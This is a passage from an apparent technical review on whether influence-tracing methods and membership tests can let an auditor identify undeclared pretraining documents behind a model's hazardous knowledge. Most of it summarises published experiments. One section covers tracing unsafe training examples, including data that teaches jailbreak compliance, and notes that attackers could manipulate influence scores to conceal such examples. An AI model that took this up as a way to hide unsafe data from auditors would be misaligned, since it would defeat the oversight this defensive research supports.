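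The 0.372 correlation is for SGD-influence, which uses every training step and allows for curvature. TracInCP makes the same mistake about the optimiser, and it also uses only a few checkpoints and ignores curvature. Its correlation would probably be lower, but errors can cancel and nobody measured it here. Deng and colleagues used TracIn only to choose fine-tuning data for Llama 3.2-1B. For each of four methods, they retrained the model on the highest-scoring examples and measured how well it predicted new text. TracIn came last in all eight comparisons, though in some the gap to the next method was within the variation between runs.

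### Why the error grows with learning rate and distance

Correcting for the optimiser does not remove the algorithm-level error. A model trained without a document follows a slightly different path from the original model, and the curvature of the loss is slightly different along that path. But the formula uses the curvature along the original path.

Each later step multiplies a document's effect by (1 − ηh), where η is the learning rate and *h* is the curvature. If η is 0.1 and *h* is 0.2 on the original path but 0.3 on the path without the document, the formula multiplies by 0.98 at each step when it should multiply by 0.97. After ten steps, it predicts that 82% of the effect survives, but the correct figure is 74%. After 100 steps, it predicts 13%, but the correct figure is 5%. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the error after 100 steps is about the same as the error after ten steps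 at the original rate.

Deng and colleagues found this pattern experimentally. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, doubling the amount of text that GPT-2 saw, and with it the number of steps, cut the correlation of AdamW-influence from 0.672 to 0.327. At 10⁻⁵, the same doubling lowered it only from 0.810 to 0.785. In the image classifiers, the correlation was nearly perfect for examples used just before training ended, at all three learning rates plotted. They also derived a way to estimate the error without retraining, and the estimate's correlation with the real error was between 0.83 and 0.89. An auditor could use it to decide which scores to distrust, but so far the evidence for it comes only from image classifiers on handwritten digits.

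Even the longer GPT-2 runs lasted only about 100 steps. Pretraining takes tens or hundreds of thousands, often at higher learning rates.

### Whole runs and short windows

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 86 million and 152 million weights from scratch on a mixture of half web text and half arithmetic. The arithmetic consisted of worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, explanations in words, and snippets of code. The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. All 200 test problems were of the missing kind, such as (7 + 45) × 3. Models trained without the arithmetic solved none of them, while the larger model trained on the mixture solved all 200.

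Lee and colleagues scored 512-token blocks of training text with MAGIC, whose scores are exact for very small changes in a block's weight. On the full run of the 86-million-weight model, nearly 45% of the blocks had no finite score. MAGIC carries a list of numbers backwards through all 30,518 steps, and the list's overall magnitude grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. Even at 0.4%, it grows by a factor of more than 10⁵² over the run, which is too large for the 32-bit numbers that computers normally use for this. Capping the magnitude gave every block a score, but the LDS was only 0.217 in one run and 0.168 in another. With 12 retrained models each, neither result is distinguishable from chance.

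The scores predicted the effects of removal far better over short windows. A *window* is a stretch of extra training that starts from a saved checkpoint and uses text the model has not yet seen. Lee and colleagues ran four 100-step windows with the larger model, at different stages of learning. For each window, they retrained from the checkpoint 48 times, each time removing a random 1% of the blocks. The LDS was 0.99 in three of the windows. It was 0.86 in the window where the model was just beginning to solve test problems, which is the stage an auditor would most want to examine.

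Predictions worsened quickly as the window grew longer. With 256 blocks per step, the smaller model's LDS ranged from 0.57 to 0.94 over 100 steps, then fell to 0.28 over 200 steps and −0.08 over 400. Batch size also affected the results, and Lee and colleagues could not fully separate its effect from that of window length, so 100 steps is not a general limit.

Lee and colleagues also tested a much simpler score, the product of a block's gradient with the query's gradient at the window's starting checkpoint. Its LDS was between −0.08 and 0.10 in four windows of the smaller model, and 0.21 and 0.13 in two windows of the larger one. This score is a single term of TracInCP's sum, so the result counts against computing scores from one checkpoint, but a sum over many checkpoints might do better, as it did for Isonuma and Titov. Lee and colleagues did not test that sum, and SOURCE exceeded their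 computing budget. An auditor should worry more that the failed scores looked sensible. They put arithmetic among the most helpful blocks and web text among the most harmful, so reading the top of the list would not have revealed the problem.

### Single documents and types of data

A ranking can predict the effect of retraining well within one run and still fail to predict it in other runs. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks in runs that differed only in batch size, optimiser or a small numerical setting, and the rankings were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Changing the random seed gave much the same result.

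Patterns by type of data did carry over. Worked examples and isolated facts were consistently over-represented among the highest-scoring 5% of blocks. In the window where the skill appeared, their share of those blocks was more than twice their share of the corpus. They were about equally over-represented among the most *harmful* 5%, so a type's presence among the highest-scoring blocks shows that the model was sensitive to it but doesn't show that it helped overall.

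To measure the overall benefit, Lee and colleagues deleted whole types of arithmetic and continued training from the checkpoint where the skill appeared. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with an average of 148 when they deleted the same number of random blocks. Without isolated facts it solved 126, and deleting either of the other two types made less difference. Ranking the four types by the effect of deleting them gave the same order as ranking them by their share of the top 5%. But the worked examples were in the same format as the test, so some of their importance may come from layout rather than arithmetic. Likewise, an auditor who writes queries as exam questions might only find evidence that the model was trained on many exams.

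In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue from results like these that researchers should use attribution to find useful properties of data, because a ranking of documents is useful only for the run that produced it. They also warn that the effect of a group is not the sum of its documents' scores, as in the earlier case of two near-identical papers.

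Document scores can be weak in practice. Coalson and colleagues (2025) used influence functions to trace toxic language in a small Pythia model with 160 million weights. Dropping the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. Penalising clusters of high-scoring *tokens* during training instead cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to a billion weights.

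### Do the remedies help an auditor?

A defender of influence tracing could fairly reply that these failures have known remedies: match the formula to the optimiser, keep the windows short, and draw conclusions about groups of documents. Quirke and colleagues similarly advise choosing the method closest to MAGIC that the budget allows. They also ran what seems to be the largest removal test so far, on hazardous biology. They fine-tuned the strongly filtered Deep Ignorance model, which has 6.9 billion weights, on 130 million tokens of mostly specialist text, then used MAGIC to score each token's effect on the biology test. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% was removed.

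This result is encouraging, but it tested MAGIC on tokens and used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged. For TracInCP with several checkpoints, the largest model in a removal test appears to be the 3-billion-weight T5-XL, also in fine-tuning. For pretraining from scratch, the models in these removal tests had at most 160 million weights. Unlike an auditor with an undeclared document, Quirke and colleagues had every batch and knew exactly when the model had learned the biology, because they had just taught it.

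AdamW-influence needs the optimiser's running averages and the contents of each batch. Deng and colleagues consider the batches easy to recover, since one can replay the training log. If the developer hid documents, however, the log is false. A few missing documents might barely change the scores of the declared ones, but the log doesn't show the step at which to start tracing a hidden document. If the auditor inserts a candidate at an arbitrary step, the score only describes the effect it would have had, as with TracInCP.

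To use short windows, the auditor has to know where to look. The query's loss narrows the search to certain segments, but these are long. If a Deep Ignorance segment covers about 5 billion tokens, as estimated earlier, and the batch size was the same as in annealing, it lasts about 1,200 steps. That is three times the window length at which scores no longer predicted anything in Lee and colleagues' experiments. The comparison is rough because Deep Ignorance also used far larger batches, but nobody has shown that scores work over such a segment. Lee and colleagues also used new training runs with known data, whereas an auditor would have to reconstruct what happened between two of the developer's checkpoints.

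A fact that the model learned gradually is even harder to trace. The auditor would have scores for many windows, each predicting the loss at the end of its own window, but the claim is about the finished model. Carrying each score forward through the rest of training brings back the errors that ruined the full-run scores. Simply adding the scores, which is roughly what TracInCP does, assumes that later training didn't change the effects they measure. The method is most likely to work if the loss fell sharply near the end of the run, when little training remains and the learning rate is usually low.

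The auditor cares about one particular run, so does not need rankings to transfer to other runs. But because they do not transfer, the auditor cannot check a document's score on a smaller model or by rerunning training with a different seed. Findings about types of data do seem to transfer, at least in small arithmetic models, so the auditor could use a stand-in model to check whether lecture notes or journal papers matter more for a kind of question. That would help describe the missing material but would not identify a particular document.

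## Do the highest-scoring documents contain the knowledge in question?

Even if an auditor's scores perfectly predicted the effect of removing each document, the document that states a fact might not rank first, because a different document often does more to change the model's answer.

### An invented fact

Suppose the lighthouse on the invented island of Vell has 212 steps. The query consists of a question about the number of steps and the answer "212", which for simplicity is a single token. Early in training, the model assigns that answer a probability of 1 in 100,000, so the loss is 11.5. The model then trains on a gazetteer that lists the step counts of many other lighthouses, and learns that such counts are usually in the low hundreds. The probability of "212" rises to 1 in 300, and the loss falls to 5.7. Later the model trains on a visitor's guide to Vell that gives the number of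 steps. The probability rises to 1 in 2, and the loss falls to 0.7.

The gazetteer lowered the loss by 5.8 and the guide by 5.0. The gazetteer therefore has the higher ideal score, although nobody could learn the number from it. The scores also depend on the order of training. If the guide had come first, it would have accounted for nearly all of the drop in loss. A second guide that came last would score close to zero, even if it stated the fact just as clearly.

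An auditor trying to identify an undeclared document wants to find a guide rather than a gazetteer. The auditor can lower the gazetteer's rank by also scoring each document against a wrong answer, such as "197", and subtracting that score from the score for the right answer. The gazetteer makes both numbers more likely by about the same amount, so its two scores nearly cancel, while the guide's do not. Auditors who use multiple-choice questions already have wrong answers available.

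### Word search against gradients

The obvious alternative to gradient tracing is ordinary text search. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It doesn't use the model, so it can only find documents that look like sources.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews how the two approaches have compared. In *Towards Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the model mT5 on simple statements of facts it did not already know. BM25 was better than TracIn at finding the sources. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang and colleagues (2025) extended gradient tracing to pretraining with TrackStar, which still trailed BM25 at finding text that states the fact. In *Procedural Knowledge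 in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion weights. Documents that supported the fact appeared in the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

These results don't show that the scores were wrong. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites Chang and colleagues' work as a case where text can have high influence without stating the fact, as the gazetteer does. But reading 500 documents per query to find a supporting one about half the time would be an inefficient way for an auditor to search.

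Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) object in *DATE-LM*, a set of standard tests for attribution methods, that earlier comparisons favoured word search. The supporting text usually repeated the query's words, so BM25 could succeed by matching them. To remove this overlap, they replaced names in the supporting text with related but wrong ones, such as Google in place of Microsoft. The trained model could then learn a coherent false fact, and they tested whether each method found the text it came from. The table gives *DATE-LM*'s results for the share of supporting documents that reached the top 50.

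| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama 3.2-1B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 |
| Similarity of the model's internal representations | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 |
| Gradient product | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 |
| Gradient product divided by the gradients' lengths | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| EK-FAC | 0.465 | 0.485 | not run |

Gradient methods beat BM25 on both small models. On the largest one, the plain gradient product, which TracInCP sums, scores below BM25, and dividing it by the gradients' lengths nearly triples its score. On the 8-billion-weight model, the best gradient method only matches a comparison of internal representations, which requires no gradients, so the results don't fully support Jiao and colleagues' conclusion that attribution consistently beats the simpler methods.

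An audit of hazardous knowledge would often involve the kind of word overlap that Jiao and colleagues removed. A specialist question contains rare technical terms, and a paper that answers it probably uses the same ones. The auditor might as well run BM25 first, because it takes very little computation. Gradient scores are more likely to help when the source is worded differently from the question, as a lecture transcript might be.

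### Models trained with and without the target text

Researchers who run tests on real pretraining data can see that a document states a fact, but they usually don't know whether the model would have answered correctly without it. To find out, Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of models, one on a whole corpus and the other on the same corpus without the sentences that their filter identified as containing a target property. They kept only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, and they call these queries attributable to the removed text. For those queries, they scored about 5 million sentences, including removed ones, and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

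This is the closest published experiment to the audit question. The filtered corpus represents the declared corpus, and the removed sentences represent the undeclared documents. Training the partner model is the clean test described earlier. The count of top-ten sentences shows whether an auditor who had the undeclared text among millions of other sentences would have found it. A real auditor has a harder job, because the undeclared text may not be among the candidates.

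The models used the GPT-2 design. They had 125 million weights for training runs of 68 million to 1.3 billion tokens, and 356 million weights for larger runs of up to 5.6 billion tokens. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three scoring methods. GradSim is the gradient product at the final checkpoint, divided by the gradients' lengths, so it resembles a single term of TracInCP. TrackStar and K-FAC, a simpler form of EK-FAC, also correct for curvature in different ways. None of the three adds scores over several checkpoints, so the experiment doesn't test whether TracInCP's sum would do better.

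Half of the study concerns grammar, where it is fairly clear what counts as a relevant sentence. Each query is a pair of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, and the model passes if it finds the correct one more probable. The four targets were:

- *there* with a quantity word ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars")
- words such as *anymore* that require a negative or similar context ("I'm not playing anymore")
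- word order in questions ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?")
- reflexives ("The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself")

The next table shows results for the 5.6-billion-token models. The last three columns give the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that had the target property. The ranking is by the difference between the scores for the correct and incorrect sentences.

| Target | Full model's accuracy | Filtered model's accuracy | Queries kept | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
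|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *There* with a quantity word | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| *Anymore* and similar words | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Word order in questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC is best in every row, but about seven of its top ten sentences for reflexives don't contain one. BM25 found reflexives perfectly, presumably because a search for *himself* returns sentences that contain *himself*. It matched K-FAC on question word order and did worse on the other two targets. Some of the misses may be labeling errors. In a sample checked by hand, the filter for question word order caught only 62% of the true cases, so a relevant sentence could count as irrelevant.

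For most targets, the share of relevant sentences changed only modestly between the smallest and largest runs, but for reflexives it was much higher in the small models. Filtering worked unevenly at small scale. On 68 million tokens, removing the reflexives raised accuracy from 58.1% to 61.7%. Each run used only one random seed, so some of these differences could be noise.

### Facts were harder

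The other half of the study is more relevant to an auditor. Sindlinger and colleagues used a set of 7,731 facts that each link two named things, such as Warsaw and Poland. The model had to rank the right answer first among 5 to 60 options under three wordings. The researchers considered only facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten sentences of the corpus, since the model had little chance of learning the rest. For each of these facts the full model knew, they removed every sentence they could find containing both names. They also removed sentences with only one of the names, unless that name was very common.

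| Who knew the fact | General corpus (601 facts) | Wikipedia (3,221 facts) |
|---|---|---|
| Full model only | 52 | 261 |
| Both models | 61 | 398 |
| Filtered model only | 30 | 158 |
| Neither | 458 | 2,404 |

The full model trained on the general corpus learned 113 facts, and the model trained on the filtered version learned 61 of them. With Wikipedia, the filtered model learned 398 of 659. The filtered models thus learned more than half of what the full models learned, even though nearly all the text that could have stated those facts had been removed. Imperfect filtering explains some of this, because the filter does not recognise every form of a name.

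The filtered models also correctly answered some questions that the full models got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to competition between answers. For instance, if filtering removes Warsaw from the corpus, the model no longer gives Warsaw instead of Prague when the question is about the Czech Republic. An auditor who could train a comparison model should therefore not treat every difference between the two models as evidence of missing text.

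For the facts that only the full model knew, at most 35% of the top ten sentences from the general corpus contained both names, and at most 26% of those from Wikipedia did. That is far better than chance, given 5 million sentences to choose from. Someone who read ten sentences would typically find two or three with both names, though a sentence can contain both without stating the fact. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind and GradSim last. BM25 did worse than TrackStar, but the comparison is unfair because the right and wrong versions of a factual query differ only in the answer. Subtracting one BM25 score from the other therefore leaves little more than a search for the answer word. BM25 improved substantially when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct version alone.

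In K-FAC's top-ten lists for the Wikipedia model, 66% of sentences contained only one of the two names, such as Paris without France, and just 19% contained both. A smaller number had the right phrase, such as "capital of", with a different country or none. Subtracting the score for a wrong answer did not help much. It cancels the effect of text on what kind of answer the model gives, but a sentence about Paris still makes "Paris" more likely than "Berlin" whatever the question is.

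About 22% of the sentences had no proper verb, like the dateline "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the division by gradient length. That division seemed useful earlier for documents with unusually long gradients, and it clearly helped in *DATE-LM*, but it also raises the scores of very short texts that consist mostly of one name. An auditor could reduce the problem by scoring passages of similar length.

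Another remedy is to score documents by their influence on something other than the ordinary loss. *Concept Influence* (Kowal and colleagues, 2026), cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, found that scores based on the ordinary loss favour text about generic concepts in the query. Scores based on a measure of the specific trait identified the relevant text more directly. For a hazardous fact, though, the auditor would first need a reliable way to measure that fact inside the model.

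### Documents that only look like the source

An auditor's candidates will probably include many documents that are on the right subject but lack the answer. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) presents a test for this problem. The researchers had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and concepts that do not exist, then further trained nine public models, each with 1 to 8 billion weights, on the articles.

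Each article also has paraphrases, which count as correct sources, and *anti-documents*, which keep the topic, the names and much of the wording but delete or change the facts needed to answer the test questions. An anti-document about Vell would describe the lighthouse in the same words as the guide but leave out the number of steps. Li and colleagues asked five short questions per article, both plainly and in disguised forms, and checked whether a correct source appeared in the top ten.

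| Form of the question | Best of 11 text-search methods | Ranker trained on known sources |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Wrapped in a role-play scenario | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Many words swapped for unrelated ones | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0% | 17.7% |

Several of the search methods compared meaning rather than exact words. Li and colleagues did not test BM25 or any gradient method, so the results show how hard the task is but not whether TracInCP would do better. They trained their ranker on examples with known true sources, using anti-documents as negative examples. The ranker used the model's internal states and text features, in a mix that depended on the model.

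An auditor might be able to build a similar ranker. The declared corpus could supply articles to practise on, provided the auditor can find questions whose answers the model clearly learned from particular declared documents. The ranker would then have to work on undeclared documents from other sources, which is a larger shift than Li and colleagues tested. Their candidate set was also tiny compared with a pretraining corpus. An auditor would do better to ask direct questions, because even the best method in the table found the source of an indirect question less than a fifth of the time.

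### Tracing unsafe behaviour to unsafe examples

Lookalikes also cause problems when the auditor is tracing a type of behaviour rather than a fact. In another *DATE-LM* test, Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless chat exchanges and trained models on the mixture. They then ranked the training examples by their influence on a separate set of unsafe exchanges. The accuracy measure is 1 when every unsafe example ranks above every harmless one, and about 0.01 for a random order.

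On Llama 3.1-8B, the gradient product scored 0.371, or 0.567 when divided by the gradients' lengths. Comparing internal representations scored 0.989. Jiao and colleagues then added safe examples that resembled the unsafe ones, such as polite refusals of toxic requests. The three scores fell to 0.234, 0.442 and 0.585 respectively. The score for WildGuard, a classifier that judges whether a text is unsafe, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. The attribution methods had responded to style and ranked many refusals near the top.

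A filtered corpus would contain plenty of harmless lookalikes, including biosafety guidance, news about outbreaks and perhaps refusals written for safety training. A developer's legitimate safety data could therefore rank high for a hazardous query and draw the auditor's attention away from a hidden paper. If the auditor only wants to find hazardous documents among those they already hold, a good classifier looks like the better tool, and it needs no checkpoints. But a classifier can't connect the documents to the model's answers. *DATE-LM* offers some evidence that attribution can. It reports that models became safer when they were retrained without the 30 examples ranked highest by LESS, another gradient method.

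*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) makes the stronger claim that its method, DABUF, beat leading classifiers on several models and datasets at finding training examples that teach a model to comply with *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to defeat its safety training). DABUF addresses the noise that builds up from adding the gradients of every token in a long answer, and it uses training examples already known to be unsafe to guide the attribution.

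This does not necessarily contradict *DATE-LM*, which tested other methods and averaged over several kinds of unsafe data. However, the hidden examples in the DABUF experiments all came from one distribution, and the paper acknowledges that real unsafe data is likely to be more varied. It also warns that an attacker could manipulate influence scores to conceal unsafe examples. This is a serious limitation in an audit because a developer who hides documents has a motive to disguise them and controls the training run.

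### When no document states the answer

All of these tests assume that a source exists. Suppose no document in the declared corpus gives the number of steps in the Vell lighthouse, but a building survey puts the height of the staircase at 53 metres and a biography of the architect says he made every step 25 centimetres high. A model that combined the two could answer 212 without having seen the number. The answer would look like evidence of a missing document even though the developer had declared everything.

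The models in Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment did something comparable when they solved a type of problem absent from their training data. Dai and colleagues' study of grammar provides more detailed evidence. They trained five models with 67 million weights on English Wikipedia text and studied 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they used influence functions to rank all 2.4 million training sentences and set aside those that contained the pattern itself. They then retrained without the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus.

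Removing the highest-scoring sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for every pattern in every model. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points. Removing sentences that BM25 picked for their shared vocabulary lowered accuracy less than removing the highest-scoring ones. So did removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern, for the five patterns where that comparison was possible. That comparison is a little unfair, because the 60,000 sentences were a random sample rather than the most influential ones.

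Before Dai and colleagues set anything aside, sentences containing the pattern made up a median of only 5.7% of the top 60,000, and at most 34.1%. Many of the other sentences shared part of the pattern's structure. For example, a typical supporting sentence for reflexives that refer back to a subject containing a relative clause was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the reflexive and the subject but no relative clause. Sindlinger and colleagues found the same kind of partial match in their lists, so many of the "misses" in their grammar results were probably relevant text.

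It is unclear how far this applies to facts, because a laboratory measurement may appear in only one paper, while thousands of sentences bear on a rule of grammar. Dai and colleagues did not check by hand how many direct examples had slipped through their filters, and accuracy generally fell most on patterns that the models had barely learned. Sindlinger and colleagues also mention a negative result by Oba and colleagues (2024), who put made-up words into training text. Models learned to use the words correctly from direct examples but not from indirect ones.

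However, models still recalled some facts after filtering. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Christoph and colleagues (2025), who also saw models recall facts linking two names that never appeared together in a sentence. They attribute this to general expectations about likely answers and to transfer from related facts. Both explanations are most plausible when the model chooses from a list, as in most hazard tests, so an auditor should also ask the question without options.

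If the model assembled the answer, influence scores should spread over the contributing documents. The survey and the biography might both rank high, but so might a gazetteer, and the scores wouldn't show that the model had combined the first two. The ranking would look much the same if the model had learned the number from an undeclared guide, because the declared documents on the subject would still rank highest and none of them would state the answer. Asking the model for the facts needed to work out the answer is a partial check. If it can't give the height of the staircase or of a step, it probably didn't calculate the number from them.

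## Does a high score show that a document was in the training data?

A high score does not show that a document was in the training data. The score only estimates how much training on the document would improve the model's performance on the query, so a document can score high even if the developer never used it. This is true even of a top-ranked document that states the answer in full.

In Remark 3.5 of the TracIn paper, Pruthi and colleagues allow for scoring documents that weren't used in training, with the caveat that those documents had no effect on the training run or the checkpoints. Such scores can help a researcher decide what data to add next, but an auditor can't infer from a high score that a document was in the training set.

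Suppose the developer trained on a chapter of a virology textbook. The auditor doesn't have the chapter, but has a student's study guide that paraphrases it, which the developer never saw. Both texts give the same facts in similar terms, so both score high, like documents A and C in the earlier example. An auditor who names the study guide as the source has correctly identified the subject of the training data but is wrong that the guide was part of it.

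Training on a document can slightly change its score, but probably by lowering it. After training on the chapter, the model predicts it better, and the chapter's gradient usually gets shorter. TracInCP uses the gradient from the checkpoint after the document's use. Suppose the probability of a key word rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the chapter but only to 0.7 in the study guide. The word's contribution to the gradient is proportional to one minus its probability, which falls to 0.2 in the chapter and 0.3 in the guide. The guide could then score higher than the chapter, even though the model never trained on the guide.

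### Comparison sets and thresholds

A score of 0.4 means little until the auditor knows what unused documents of the same kind score. That requires a *comparison set*: documents of similar subject, type and length that the developer is known not to have used. For each candidate, the auditor can compute

p = (1 + number of comparison documents that score at least as high) / (1 + number of comparison documents)

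If the candidate is an unused document just like the others, it is equally likely to have any rank, and *p* will be 0.01 or lower at most 1% of the time.

Documents written after training ended are an obvious comparison group because the developer can't have used them, but they also differ from older text in ways unrelated to membership in the training data, such as naming recent outbreaks. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark for membership tests, has this flaw because it compares Wikipedia articles from before and after a model's cutoff date. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) cites later analyses showing that date cues make the two groups trivially easy to tell apart. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) also describes results from such splits as unreliable.

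An auditor can check for this problem with a "blind" classifier, which uses only the texts, not the model. If the classifier can separate the candidates from the comparison documents, a membership test might be relying on the same differences between the texts. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026), a study of fine-tuned models, ran this check on its scientific papers, code and encyclopedia articles, and the classifiers could not readily predict membership.

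An even better comparison document is available if an author wrote two versions of a passage, chose one at random to publish and kept the other private. Few virology authors will have done this.

The auditor should fix the threshold for *p* before looking at the scores, because otherwise they could adjust it until a favourite candidate passes. They also have to allow for the number of candidates they test. Among 10,000 unused candidates, about 100 will have a *p* of 0.01 or lower by chance. The crudest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of candidates. Keeping the chance of any false accusation below 5% would then require a *p* of at most 0.000005 for each candidate, which is impossible with fewer than 199,999 comparison documents.

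The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less demanding. It limits the expected share of false accusations among the flagged documents to *q*, a level the auditor chooses. The auditor sorts the *n* candidates by *p*, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest *p* is at most k × q/n, and flags the first *k*. With 10,000 candidates and *q* at 10%, the auditor can flag ten documents only if the tenth-smallest *p* is at most 0.0001, which requires at least 9,999 comparison documents. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) applies this idea to training data and calls the standard procedure conservative, because it allows for the possibility that every candidate is unused. In an audit, nearly all of them probably are, so the procedure is only slightly stricter than necessary.

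### Most flagged documents may be innocent

In a hypothetical audit, the developer trained on 10 of the 10,000 candidate documents. The membership test correctly flags 80% of those 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Used | Not used |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | about 100 |
| Not flagged | 2 | about 9,890 |

Only about 7% of the flagged documents were used. A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds strict, but there are 999 unused documents for every used one. In general,

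odds that a flagged document was used = (used candidates / unused candidates) × (hit rate / false-alarm rate)

which here gives (10/9,990) × (80/1), or about 0.08. For even half of the flagged documents to be real hits, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.08%.

Published results often hide this problem because researchers test on equal numbers of used and unused examples. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026), which is not specific to language models, recalculated such results assuming that 10% of the examples were used. Only 16 of 61 combinations of test and dataset remained reliable. The share of used documents in the example above is a hundred times lower than 10%.

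Even with better statistics, an influence score alone would not show whether a document was in the training data. The score barely responds to whether the model trained on a document, which is the main difference left when the comparison documents closely match the candidates in content. If they match poorly, a low *p* might only mean that the candidate is more relevant to the query. The auditor needs to measure something that training on a document reliably changes.

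### The memorisation test

One such thing is the document's own loss. Choi and colleagues compare it with the loss on held-out text, which the developer set aside and did not train on:

M(d, w) = (average loss on held-out text at weights *w*) − L(d, w)

A higher *M* means that the model predicts the document unusually well. The test looks at how much *M* jumps over a segment:

jump(d, i) = M(d, w_i) − M(d, w_i−1)

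Suppose that during segment 40 the average held-out loss falls from 3.00 to 2.98, the chapter's loss from 3.10 to 2.90, and the study guide's from 3.12 to 3.05. *M* then rises by 0.18 for the chapter, from −0.10 to 0.08, and by 0.05 for the guide, from −0.12 to −0.07. The guide's *M* rises a little because the guide shares the chapter's content, but it rises less than the chapter's because the model was trained only on the chapter's wording.

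Choi and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2023. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, *M* for the data in a segment peaked at the checkpoint immediately after that segment and then gradually declined. Pythia models showed the same pattern, more clearly with a billion weights than with 70 million. The effect depended on the real order of the training data, because it did not appear when they compared the checkpoints with a different order.

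Measuring the jump is a more direct test of membership than an influence score because it detects a change that happened during training, whereas an influence score predicts how a document would affect the query. It requires no query, and the jump depends partly on the document's exact wording, so it can distinguish the chapter from its paraphrase.

Choi and colleagues designed the test to check whether a developer trained on its *declared* data, so they could average over many documents. Results for individual documents are much noisier. In the matching segment, most texts had a jump above the median for held-out text, but by definition half of the held-out texts did too.

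An auditor with a candidate document also doesn't know which segment to examine. If they calculate the jump for 100 segments and keep the largest, every unused document has 100 chances to show a large jump by luck, so they have to run the same search on the comparison documents. The effect also seemed weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate was low. This is a problem for testing models like those in *Deep Ignorance*, which were trained on most of their scientific papers in the final phase.

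### How well membership tests work now

*Hubble* provides unusually clean evidence because Wei and colleagues chose at random which texts to include in the training data. They pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion weights on up to 500 billion tokens of web text, to which they added book passages, synthetic biographies and exam questions. They inserted each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, choosing the number at random. They first removed 7,540 existing documents that matched the texts, so the counts should be accurate.

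They then tried four membership tests on the finished models, all based on the probabilities the models give to the text. The table shows the best result of the four in each case, for models trained on 500 billion tokens. Results are measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen used text looks more like a training text than a randomly chosen unused one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Copies in training | Book passages, 8B model | Biographies, 8B model | Exam questions, 8B model | Book passages, 1B model |
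|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.571 | 0.580 | 0.520 |
| 4 | 0.620 | 0.686 | 0.731 | 0.530 |
| 16 | 0.813 | 0.897 | 0.943 | 0.605 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.825 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At least with the larger model, the tests go from nearly useless for a text the model saw once to nearly perfect for one it saw 64 times. As a control, Wei and colleagues ran the same tests on models that had seen none of the inserted texts. Some of those scores also reached 0.545, though these were for the more heavily repeated groups, where scores were noisier because there were fewer texts.

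Wei and colleagues do not give hit rates at a low false-alarm rate, which matter more to an auditor than AUC. As a rough conversion, if the scores of used and unused texts follow bell curves of equal width, a test with a false-alarm rate of 1% would catch about 1.5% of the used texts at an AUC of 0.545, about 14% at 0.813 and about 92% at 0.996. Even at an AUC of 0.996, the auditor in the earlier example would get about 9 true hits and 100 false ones. A stricter threshold would improve that ratio, but no threshold makes a test with an AUC of 0.545 useful for single documents.

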